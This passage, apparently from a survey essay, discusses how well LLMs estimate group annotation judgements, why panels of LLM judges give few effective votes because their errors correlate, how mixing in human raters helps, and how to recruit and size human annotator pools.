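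Training a model on real annotators' ratings doesn't help much either. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 annotations from 2,614 annotators to predict a person's rating from the text and the person's age, gender, race and education. The traits improved predictions for annotators in the training data, but an arbitrary ID number for each person improved them much more. The traits barely improved predictions for new annotators.

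Traits helped mostly with people whose combination of traits was unique, which suggests that the model was using the traits to identify individuals. This agrees with Alipour and colleagues' finding that demographic traits explain very little about whether an LLM and a person will give the same label. A persona built from such traits is unlikely to imitate an individual accurately. Estimating a group's judgement is easier, because much of the variation between individuals averages out.

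### The error of an averaged estimate

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, treat predicting a group's judgement as a statistical estimation problem. Neither a person nor an LLM can observe what share of a whole group would object to a comment, so both have to estimate it, and the better judge is the one with the smaller error.

Call the true share f, and suppose that k people, or k runs of an LLM, each estimate it:

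estimateᵢ = f + b + rᵢ

The bias b is the average error of this kind of judge on this item. The remainder rᵢ differs from one estimate to the next, averages zero and has variance V. Any two remainders have correlation γ, which is the *error correlation* between the judges. Averaging the k estimates leaves b unchanged, so the expected squared error is b² plus the variance of the average remainder. That variance contains k variances of size V and k(k − 1) covariances of size γV, all divided by k²:

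[kV + k(k − 1)γV] / k² = γV + (1 − γ)V / k

The full formula is therefore

expected squared error = b² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. Extra estimates do nothing about bias, and they do nothing about the part of the error that the judges share, which may come from following the same news or, for LLMs, from training on the same text. (Mixing different models can reduce the shared part somewhat.)

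The alternative to estimating is to ask members of the group for their own judgement. Each of these direct raters answers yes (1) or no (0), with variance f(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the group that would say yes. If the k raters are a random sample of the group, they have no bias and their errors are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error of their average is f(1 − f)/k.

If 30% of the group would object, one direct rater's answer has variance 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An LLM estimate that is off by 0.20 has a squared error of 0.04, so it is about as accurate as the average of five direct raters (0.21 / 0.04 = 5.25). An estimate that is off by 0.40 has a squared error of 0.16 and is only as accurate as one or two raters. The table gives the number of direct raters whose average would be as accurate as one LLM estimate.

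| Share of the group that would object | LLM off by 0.10 | LLM off by 0.20 | LLM off by 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 21 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

An error of 20 percentage points is large, and the LLM compares well with a single rater only because one yes or no is a crude estimate of a percentage. The average of fifty direct raters would typically be off by about 6 points. Averaging fifty runs of the same LLM would not reduce its error that far, because the bias would remain. The LLM's advantage also shrinks when almost everyone in the group agrees, since a single rater is then usually close to the group's average.

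### LLM estimates compared with people's

To measure these errors, Amin and colleagues used 120 online comments that crowdworkers in the United States had rated for toxicity. On average, 55 women and 54 men gave their own view of each comment, and the share of each group who called it toxic served as the correct answer. Amin and colleagues also added ratings from non-binary people, but could recruit only about 15 per comment. Separate participants and LLMs from several families then estimated what percentage of each group would call the comment toxic, without seeing the real ratings.

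For all three groups, a single estimate from the GPT models in the main comparison had a lower squared error than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. For women's judgements, one LLM estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct labels. That accuracy would mean an error of 20 to 26 percentage points on a comment to which 30% of women object. The comparison slightly favoured the direct labels, because they also defined the correct answer. This matters because many annotation projects buy only three to five labels per item, and often none of the annotators belong to the group whose judgement is being estimated.

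However, some LLMs did worse than people, and a larger model was not always better than a mid-sized one from another family. Adding definitions of toxicity and its levels to the instructions generally helped the open GPT models, but adding three worked examples made GPT-5.1 worse. A project team needs labels from some members of the group to tell whether its LLM is off by 20 points or 40.

People did particularly badly when they estimated the views of a group they didn't belong to, especially when women estimated men's judgements. Amin and colleagues explain this by splitting bias into two parts, one from a distorted picture of who is in the group and one from turning that picture into a number. When both parts shift the estimate in the same direction, its squared error is larger than the sum of their separate squared errors. For example, a man who estimates women's views of harassment may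 know few of the women who object most, and may also start from his own higher threshold. If each error lowers his estimate by 0.10, the total squared error is 0.04, while the separate squared errors add up to only 0.02.

They suggest that the two parts of the bias are less closely linked in LLMs because one comes mainly from the training text and the other from post-training. They acknowledge that the evidence for this is weak. Post-training a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model cut the variance of its estimates from 0.033 to 0.001 and raised its average bias from 0.009 to 0.098, so the two stages do affect error differently. But nobody can observe the two parts of the bias separately. The bias figures are also averages over all the comments, so overestimates cancel underestimates, and a figure close to zero doesn't show that the model was right about any particular comment.

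### Narrow groups, rare groups and reasoning

Amin and colleagues used DICES-350 to test narrower groups. The dataset has no human estimates of how groups would judge, so it shows only how LLM error changes. All 16 LLMs became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latino women. Error also tended to be higher for groups that make up a smaller share of the population. For example, it tended to be higher for Black raters than for white raters.

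Part of this increase may come from noise in the data. DICES-350 has only about 11 people for each combination of race and gender, so the narrowest group has at most about 20 raters. Its "correct" share is therefore a rough estimate, and any noise in it counts as LLM error. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because for several models the error fell when the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to those with no more than a high school education. The number of traits in a description is evidently a poor guide to how well an LLM can estimate the group's judgements.

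An LLM can also achieve a low error without distinguishing between groups. If it can identify nasty comments, its percentages will be reasonable for every group, even if they are the same for men and women. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether the predicted *difference* between two groups correlated with the real difference across comments. For men and women, the correlation was 0.27 for people estimating their own group's views and 0.34 for the best LLM, but the gap between these correlations was not significant.

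When people estimated how differently men and non-binary people would judge, their estimates had a correlation of 0.31 with the measured differences. The correlation was less than 0.08 for three prominent LLMs with reasoning switched on. This is the best evidence that people have an advantage with a less common group, but it isn't strong. The p-values for those three models were between 0.02 and 0.03 in a test of 19 models, and GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning did about as well as people. The measured differences are also noisy because there were only 15 non-binary raters per comment, which limits how well any judge could do.

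More reasoning made some estimates worse. In one case, 89% of the non-binary raters judged a comment calling men trash to be toxic. Qwen3 32B reasoned that the comment did not target non-binary people and predicted 42%. Amin and colleagues call this *criterion drift*, because the model stops predicting how people will judge and starts applying a definition of toxicity. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have done something similar in Ni and colleagues' study, where it focused on the annotation guidelines.

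The drift doesn't always make estimates worse. On the non-binary ratings, it lowered them, which helped Qwen3 8B, whose average estimate without reasoning was 79%, compared with a real average of 63%. The same shift hurt models whose estimates were already slightly too low. The explanation comes from reading a selection of reasoning traces, so it is less certain than the measured errors.

All these results concern toxicity and chatbot safety, and Amin and colleagues warn against extending them to political or cultural values without new tests. Their method estimates the group's average, which is a serious limit on a five-point scale because the same average can come from general indifference or from two opposed camps. This matters less for yes-or-no questions, where the share who say yes also determines how evenly the group is split.

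An average also leaves out people's reasons, such as recognising a local slur that most of the group doesn't know. Asking for group estimates can therefore make an LLM underestimate disagreement less, but it doesn't improve opinion coverage.

### Whether to ask people anyway

Some critics think the people affected should be asked no matter how accurate the estimate is. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviews 16 papers and products that replace research participants with LLMs, mostly to save time and money. The stated benefits also included more diverse data in eight cases and protecting people from harm in six. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may overcome practical faults, such as invented facts, outdated attitudes and poor knowledge of minority views, but argue that substitution would still conflict with three values.

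Two of these, *representation* and *inclusion*, concern power. Full participation means that a project responds to people's interests and gives them some control over it. Even someone who only labels data can refuse, withdraw, complain, or report an unethical project to a regulator or the press. When an LLM replaces these people, their power passes to the developer. The paper calls it particularly ironic to simulate marginalised groups as a remedy for having excluded them.

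The third value is *understanding*. Researchers interpret an answer partly by imagining themselves in the respondent's position, and Agnew and colleagues doubt that anyone can credibly do this with an LLM.

Interviews with people who have taken part in group decisions give some support to the argument about power. In these interviews, reported in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants judged a decision's legitimacy by whether they could see how it was made and whether it felt fair even when they lost. Several did not accept majority support as sufficient, so an accurate estimate of that support would not have satisfied them. However, the interviews were about collective decisions, and people may care much less about who labels a training set.

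The argument about understanding is weaker against group estimates, because a predicted percentage can be checked against what members of the group actually say, whether or not anyone can imagine being an LLM. The argument would be stronger against using an LLM to explain *why* a group objects.

One reply to the argument about power is that ordinary annotation gives people very little power. A crowdworker who labels 24 comments for under two dollars has no say in how the labels are used. Agnew and colleagues themselves criticise projects that call such work participation. They can fairly answer that the right to refuse or complain still has some value, and that the remedy for weak participation is to strengthen it. But using an LLM clearly loses less in ordinary annotation than in a public consultation, where hearing from citizens is much of the purpose.

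The value of an LLM's estimate also depends on the realistic alternative, which is often a small sample that leaves out most of the group too. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on LLM-based "digital twins" that predict citizens' policy preferences, found that adding their predictions to a sample of under 30% estimated the collective preference more accurately than the sample alone. The thesis also warns that people who trust a digital twin may stop trying to understand what they are voting on, and that accuracy doesn't settle how humans should remain involved.

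Many researchers take a middle position. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) defends using LLMs for simulations that complement human participants without replacing them. Wang and colleagues consider annotation one of the less harmful uses of personas, and accept it in some cases where human labels would cost too much. They also see a case for LLMs where the work would expose people to distressing material, but caution that being able to replace people with an LLM doesn't mean we should. Amin and colleagues agree that direct participation may matter more than statistical accuracy when the stakes are high. They propose using LLMs to estimate broad averages so that more of the budget for human annotation can go to cases where people's involvement matters.

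I think the objection is decisive when being heard is part of the purpose, as in a consultation, and fairly weak when a company needs a rough toxicity score for each of a million old comments. Moderation rules that affect a particular group lie in between, because its members may reasonably want a say in the rules without wanting to read every abusive post. Agnew and colleagues set conditions that suit this case well: participants help set the agenda, monitor whether the LLM represents their views, and have a way to object when it doesn't. They also accept that some communities may prefer to give up the work altogether, provided someone asks them first.

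## Panels of several LLMs and panels that mix LLMs with people

An obvious remedy for one LLM judge's blind spots is to take a majority vote among several LLMs from different companies. The reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that a majority is more reliable than its members if each member is right more often than wrong and they err independently. If nine independent voters are each right 68% of the time, their majority will be right on about 87% of yes-or-no questions.

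Averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share, as the error formula for averaged group estimates showed. A panel of LLMs is therefore worth its cost only if its members make different mistakes.

### Counting effective votes

Give each judge an error score of 1 on an item where it departs from the reference label and 0 where it matches. For a judgement task, the reference is usually the majority label. The variance part of the earlier error formula, rewritten for n judges whose errors each have variance v and share an error correlation ρ, is

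v [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent judges would have variance v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the panel:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.13, so the result is 9 / 4.13 = 2.18. More judges would hardly help, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6.

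| Error correlation | Effective votes from 9 judges | Limit with unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula describes how precise the panel's average error is. It doesn't predict how often the majority will be right, which also depends on how accurate each judge is and on which judges make mistakes on the same items.

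### LLM juries in practice

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine LLMs from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The LLMs judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People often disagree about this, and each of the dataset's 1,000 items has labels from 100 people. On two similar datasets, the nine LLMs supplied 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes.

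The panel's vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, compared with 67.5% for its average member and 71.8% for its best one. On the other two datasets, the best single LLM beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached 94% on the first dataset. When all nine LLMs agreed, they still disagreed with the human majority 9% of the time.

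Judges could err together because some items are hard for everyone. To check this, Kohli shuffled each LLM's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. So shared difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, explains only a small part of the correlation.

Using LLMs from different developers didn't help much either. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Telling the LLMs to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

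A panel is sometimes a better choice than a single LLM, because finding the best LLM requires human labels and a panel at least protects a project against choosing a bad one. A panel can also outperform all of its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt outperformed every individual judge, even though it supplied only about 2.6 effective votes. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the questions had an answer key, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

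Asking the same LLM several times is worse still. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) formed juries by sampling one model repeatedly at a fairly high temperature. They tested them on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between two replies. Errors within a jury correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. By the formula, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes.

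A single vote from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time, a jury of three votes 47.5% and a jury of five 48.2%. This is a poor illustration of a jury because the model did worse than a coin toss, so adding independent votes would have lowered accuracy. The LLMBar juries taken together are better evidence. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while those that used the measured correlation were off by 0.8. Juries of different models were also less accurate than they would be if their votes were independent.

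Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of chatbot replies. The models were right 92% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.56, so the three supplied 1.41 effective votes. Each model made only about 32 errors, so the correlation estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where accuracy was only 71%, the correlation was 0.60.

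Hossain and colleagues raised a panel of six strong models from 1.88 effective votes to 3.83 by adding five small open models that were right only 66% of the time. The majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the three models named above reached 93.3% on their own. Part of the extra independence comes from the difference in error rates. If one judge errs on 8% of items and another on 34%, the correlation between their errors can't exceed 0.41, even if the weak judge repeats all the strong judge's errors. A low correlation with a much weaker judge is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it seems.

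Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Ten LLMs judging 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but there are still only 100 pairs. In the worst case Hossain and colleagues found, the test showed a significant preference in 79% of resampled sets when it counted every vote separately, but in only 52% when it counted each pair once. The two methods almost always agreed on mathematics items.

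### Correcting for shared habits

LLM judges share some biases, such as scoring long answers too highly. Statisticians call a feature like length a *confounder* when it affects the judges' scores but isn't part of what the scores are supposed to measure. If a confounder sways most of the judges, it determines the result of a majority vote.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to estimate such confounders and remove their influence, using only the table of scores that the judges gave. Their method starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, Θ, which shows how far two judges' scores still move together after allowing for all the other judges. It then splits this matrix into two parts:

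Θ = S − L

S has few nonzero entries off its diagonal and represents direct links between particular judges. L represents a small number of hidden factors that each influence many judges. CARE assumes the strongest factor in L is quality, treats the rest as confounders, and gives the most weight to the judges that follow the quality factor most closely. A second version, for yes-or-no labels and preferences, sorts the judges into three nearly independent groups and uses patterns across all three to separate the factors.

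With panels of 11 to 20 small models, CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores, and one of its two versions was the most accurate method on five of six datasets with labels or preferences. On toxic comments, CARE was 77.8% accurate, compared with 69.1% for a majority vote and 73.9% for the best existing alternative. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is less impressive, because it is measured against a majority vote on a dataset where simply averaging the scores achieves most of that reduction. Compared with averaging, CARE reduces error by about 9%.

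The two versions also differ a good deal in accuracy. On one set of preferences, the first version was right 54.3% of the time, the second 69.5%, and a majority vote 62.6%. A project would need some human labels to find out which version to trust.

Other ways of reweighting the votes have helped less. Kohli tried weighting the LLMs by accuracy and a classical method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. He doubts that confounder-aware methods can overcome the same limit, though he did not test CARE, whose gains come from different tasks and weaker judges.

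CARE is also risky for minority views. To identify quality, Zhao and colleagues assume that it causes the strongest shared variation in the judges' scores, while confounders are weaker or affect only some judges. A blind spot that all the judges share could therefore be mistaken for quality. And if only two of the twenty models were sensitive to a regional slur, their scores would look like a confounder. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor instead, but this only helps if some of the raters know the slur.

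### Adding people to the panel

People are a more promising source of different errors. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) compared people with 18 LLMs on news headlines about men and women, young and old people, and white and African American people. Half of the headlines were genuine, and in the other half researchers had swapped the groups. Each judge rated on a five-point scale how likely a headline was to be true. This task has an answer key, unlike a judgement task, so errors can be measured directly.

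They measured how far two judges err together with Yule's Q:

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁)

N₁₁ is the number of headlines that both judges got right, N₀₀ is the number that both got wrong, and the other two are the numbers that only one judge got right. Q averaged 0.855 among LLMs, 0.387 among people and 0.548 in mixed groups. These figures can't replace the correlation in the formula for effective votes, because Q is usually larger. For example, if two judges are both right on 50 headlines out of 100, both wrong on 30 and each right alone on 10, their Q is 0.875 but their correlation is only 0.58.

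People gained more from pooling than LLMs did. Individuals were right 55% of the time on average, and groups of eight who averaged their ratings were right 61.1% of the time. Pooling raised LLMs' accuracy from 61% to 65.2%. The table gives the accuracy of groups of eight, in per cent. "Top LLMs" are those with the best scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Method of combining ratings | People | Random LLMs | People and random LLMs | Top LLMs | People and top LLMs |
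|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 61.1 | 65.2 | 64.1 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| One weight per member | 67.1 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| Separate weights by topic | 74.9 | 70.1 | 77.7 | 75.2 | 81.3 |

With a simple average, groups that mixed people with randomly chosen LLMs did slightly worse than LLMs alone. Mixing people with the top LLMs worked better. Part of this gain may come from having fewer mediocre LLMs, since Abels and Lenaerts found that LLM-only groups got worse as they included lower-ranked LLMs. Separate weights for age, gender and ethnicity helped groups of people most, because different people were good at different topics. With these weights, groups of people did better than groups of randomly chosen LLMs.

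Pooling did not remove the LLMs' shared bias. They gave genuine good news about white people a likelihood 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than genuine good news about African Americans, compared with a gap of 0.17 for people. On altered headlines about gender, only a minority of the LLMs had a significant bias in favour of women, but the LLMs' average did. Abels and Lenaerts describe this as amplification, but the bias in the average (0.11) is the same size as the mean of the individual biases. Averaging made the bias easier to detect by removing the random variation around it. A majority vote can increase a bias, by turning a slight lean that most members share into a decision that looks unanimous.

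Groups that mixed LLMs with people and took a simple average of their judgements kept most of the ethnic bias (0.21 with random LLMs), so adding people isn't enough by itself. Using separate weights for each topic reduced the bias to about 0.05, which was no longer significant. Learning those weights required headlines already known to be true or false. The study used a single dataset and LLMs that are now about two years old.

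### When a less accurate vote helps

Suppose that three LLMs are each right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes. Their majority is also right 80% of the time. Now replace two of them with people who are each right with probability q and err independently. The new majority is right if the LLM is right and at least one person is, or if the LLM is wrong and both people are right:

0.8 × [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.2 × q²

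Suppose an LLM that is right 80% of the time answers a yes/no question alongside two people who are each right with probability q, the majority answer is used, and their errors are independent. If q = 0.7, the panel is right 82.6% of the time, so adding two less accurate people improves on the LLM alone. Accuracy falls to 69.9% if q = 0.55, and the panel matches the LLM alone when q is two-thirds.

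This threshold is lower for weaker LLMs. For LLMs that are right 61% of the time, it is about 56%, almost exactly the accuracy of the participants in the headline study. That fits the slight loss from simple mixing, although real LLMs don't always make mistakes on the same items and the groups had eight members.

Weights relax the requirement, because a panel can then use a less accurate person without giving that person an equal say. For averaged scores from unbiased judges, a small weight on a new judge reduces the panel's squared error whenever

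ρ < (panel's typical error) / (new judge's typical error)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A person whose ratings are typically twice as far off as the panel's is therefore useful if the correlation is below 0.5.

The same principle applies to choosing LLMs. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) improved panels of five and seven LLMs by replacing at most two members. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels became much more diverse, but their accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

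### Minority views in a better panel

A more accurate panel can still leave out a minority view, and a panel of fully independent people does so most reliably. Suppose again that 20% of people would call a comment offensive. In a panel of nine people drawn at random, the majority would choose "offensive" only 2% of the time, and in a larger random panel even less often.

Keeping all the votes and reporting the split helps only a little when the voters are LLMs. Li and colleagues compared the split among 32 LLMs with the split among 100 people on the same three kinds of task that Kohli used. The LLMs' split was about as accurate as the split among 2.3, 3.8 or 3.4 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset. They extrapolate that adding more LLMs of the same kind would never raise this above 4.0 people.

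An LLM panel sometimes gives the answer that only a minority of people chose. In Kohli's main experiment, all nine LLMs disagreed with the human majority on 51 items, most of which had badly divided people. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. Scoring these items as errors hides how many people agreed with the LLMs, but reporting only the panel's answer would hide that more people disagreed.

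Mixed panels have a further problem when no answer key exists. Abels and Lenaerts had one for their headlines, so they could give more weight to people who were often right. A project that learned its weights from majority labels would give the least weight to people who regularly dissent, even when they have good reason to. The human votes would then improve the estimate of the majority label, but the minority view would disappear from the result.

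A project that wants both can use the weighted vote for its single label and store the human labels separately, without weights. Those labels are more likely to include dissent if the project asks more people. If 20% of the population objects, three randomly chosen people include at least one objector 49% of the time, and nine people do so 87% of the time.

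## Who belongs in the human pool and how many of them

Whether human annotators protect minority views depends on whom a project recruits, how many of them judge each item, and what the project does with their answers. Sending an item to people instead of an LLM is not enough, because those people may all hold the majority view.

### What a random panel leaves out

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a large annotator pool, and a project draws n people at random for each item. The chance that at least one of them belongs to the group is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for a panel of three and 41% for a panel of five. To form the majority of a panel of three, the group needs at least two of the places, and the probability of that is

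3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

| People per item | At least one member | At least two members | Members form the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% | almost never |

Asking more people therefore helps the group only if the project keeps every label. Even then, the project needs 22 people per item for a 90% chance of including at least one member, and one person's answer is weak evidence of what the rest of the group thinks.

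Measuring a small group's views requires far fewer people with a *quota*, which fixes how many people a project recruits from each group, than with random recruitment. If 30% of the group would object to an item, one member's yes-or-no answer has variance 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Estimating the group's share with a standard error of 10 percentage points therefore takes 0.21 / 0.1² = 21 members. If the group makes up 10% of the recruitment pool, random recruitment needs about 210 people to find that many.

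Recruiting more members than the group's share of the population (*oversampling*) also sharpens the comparison with everyone else. If m members and r other people judge an item, and 30% of each would object, then

squared standard error of the difference = 0.21/m + 0.21/r

For a fixed total, this is smallest when m = r. The price is a less precise estimate for the population as a whole, because the project now has to weight each group's average by its true share:

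squared standard error for the population = 0.1² × 0.21/m + 0.9² × 0.21/r

| Members among 100 people | Standard error of the difference | Standard error for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 30 | 10.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 9.2 points | 5.9 points |

Going from 10 members to 30 removes a third of the error in the comparison and adds less than half a point to the error for the population. Going on to 50 gains little. Moderate oversampling is therefore a good default for a project that wants both figures. (A project that uses human labels to correct an LLM can instead send more of them to the groups on which the LLM errs most.)

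Weighting answers by each group's share of the population can change the estimate. If a group makes up 10% of the population, and half its members and 20% of everyone else would object, then 23% of the population would object. An unweighted pool with equal numbers from the group and from everyone else would give an estimate of 35%.

### Differences between and within demographic groups

Most projects set quotas by demographic category. For DICES-350, the chatbot safety dataset, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. Recruitment and quality checks left the pool less balanced than planned. Of the 104 people they kept, 49 belonged to Generation Z, and the ethnic groups ranged in size from 13 multiracial raters to 25 white raters.

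Among these groups, Latine raters agreed with one another most by Krippendorff's alpha, but white raters agreed most by the share who chose the most common answer. The two measures can differ when a group nearly always answers "safe", because that produces large majorities but not necessarily a high alpha.

High agreement within a group doesn't show that its members see things differently from other people, since everyone may agree on an easy task. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, therefore divide one kind of agreement by the other:

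group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between members and non-members

A value of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. To test whether a higher value could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters and count how often a random group scores as high. They also cite an analysis in which safety ratings hardly differed by ethnicity or gender alone but differed between combinations of the two. A pool balanced separately on each trait can miss such differences, for example if most of its Black raters are men.

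The largest test of combinations of traits is DIVE, a dataset about the safety of AI-generated images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) divided 637 people into 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images, together with the prompts that produced them, and every image received ratings from 20 to 30 groups. At $22.50 per person, the ratings cost about $14 per image. The cost grows quickly with each new trait, since adding one with two levels would double the number of groups to 60.

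Overall agreement was low (alpha 0.24), partly because Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that had already divided trained raters. When raters scored harm to themselves on a five-point scale, women gave a higher rating than men with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, but only 0.503 between Generation Z and people aged 44 and over. The first two probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when raters judged how harmful *others* would find the image.

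Some combinations of race and generation were more cohesive than the broad groups. The group association index was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole, about 1.3 for Black millennials and about 1.4 for Black members of Generation Z. Only these three results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Even an index of 1.4 leaves plenty of disagreement within the group. If a group's agreement with outsiders were 0.24, its internal agreement would be about 0.34.

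Rastogi and colleagues call demographics a crucial proxy for people's viewpoints, whereas Alipour and colleagues found that they explain very little about whether an LLM and a person agree. Both can be right, because a trait can considerably shift a group's decisions even if it barely helps predict any one member's answer. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large one would object to an image. Group membership explains only 4% of the variance in individual answers (0.01 out of 0.25). But a majority vote of five people would reject the image 68% of the time if all five came from the first group, and 32% of the time if they all came from the second.

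Rastogi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their data. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and repeated this 100 times. The "bias" category had 450 images. Panels of Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 images in it that panels of other people usually passed. That is about 6% of the category, enough for a platform to notice, even though no one could reliably guess a rater's ethnicity from a rating.

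Demographic quotas are a reasonable way to avoid leaving a group out of the pool, but they don't guarantee a range of opinions. Twenty-one members of a group may all be students in one city, and people who share an unusual view may have no demographic trait in common.

### More items or more people per item

A human budget of 1,000 labels can cover 1,000 items once each, or 50 items with 20 labels each. Suppose first that the project wants an average over all items, such as the share of comments that people find offensive. Its squared standard error is roughly

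I/N + P/R + E/(NK)

where N is the number of items, K the number of labels per item, and R the number of different people who took part. I measures how much items differ from each other, P how much people differ in general strictness, and E all remaining variation. A fixed budget fixes NK and therefore the last term. Spreading the labels over more items always reduces the first.

The standard error depends on the number of people as well as the number of labels. Suppose the variance is 0.05 between items (I), 0.02 between people (P) and 0.14 for the remaining error (E). If 1,000 people each label a different item, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. If ten people each label 100 different items, the number of labels is the same but the standard error is 4.7 points, because one very strict person now affects a tenth of the data.

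Learning how people divide on a *particular* item is a different problem, because labels on other items don't help. When opinion is evenly split, the estimate of the split has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five labels and 11 with twenty.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice for the common case of using human labels to decide which of two models is better. They simulated human answers that resembled those in existing datasets. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the simulated people, and model B's distribution was 30% noise. They then looked for the fewest labels a statistical test needed to show that A was better. One version of the test compared majority labels, and another compared the full split of answers.

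| Dataset | Comparing majority labels | Comparing full splits |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| D3code (offensive comments, 21 countries) | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 labels, 100 per item | 250 labels, 240 per item |

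Korn and Welty (2026) report in *Building better AI benchmarks* that, with two or three answer options, capturing the majority label called for many items with one or two raters each, while capturing the full split of answers called for many raters per item. They conclude from this that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten.

This advice needs some care because it can leave very few items to test. A thousand labels at 120 per item cover only eight comments, and the 250 labels in the last row cover a single tweet. A test on so few items can detect a model whose errors are spread evenly across items, as model B's were, but it would miss a model that fails only on comments about disability. The best number of raters also depends on the criterion. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead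 of the most significant test, the best number for comparing full splits was between one and eight on all the real datasets. They have also not checked the simulation against newly collected labels.

The simulation treated every label as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption by resampling real labels and keeping track of who gave them. In the toxic comment data, each batch of 20 comments was labelled by the same people. When the researchers ignored this grouping, 500 labels seemed enough to tell the two models apart by majority label, but the requirement rose to 2,500 when they kept each batch's raters together. They tested only a few budget sizes, so the fivefold increase is approximate. When they compared the models by how the labels were split instead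 of by majority, accounting for the grouping raised the requirement from 500 to 1,000 labels and the best number of raters from 9 to 20.

The same experiments cast doubt on the rule that majority labels need only one or two raters. On DICES-350, comparing by majority label took 5,000 labels, and 40 raters per conversation gave the best result with that many labels.

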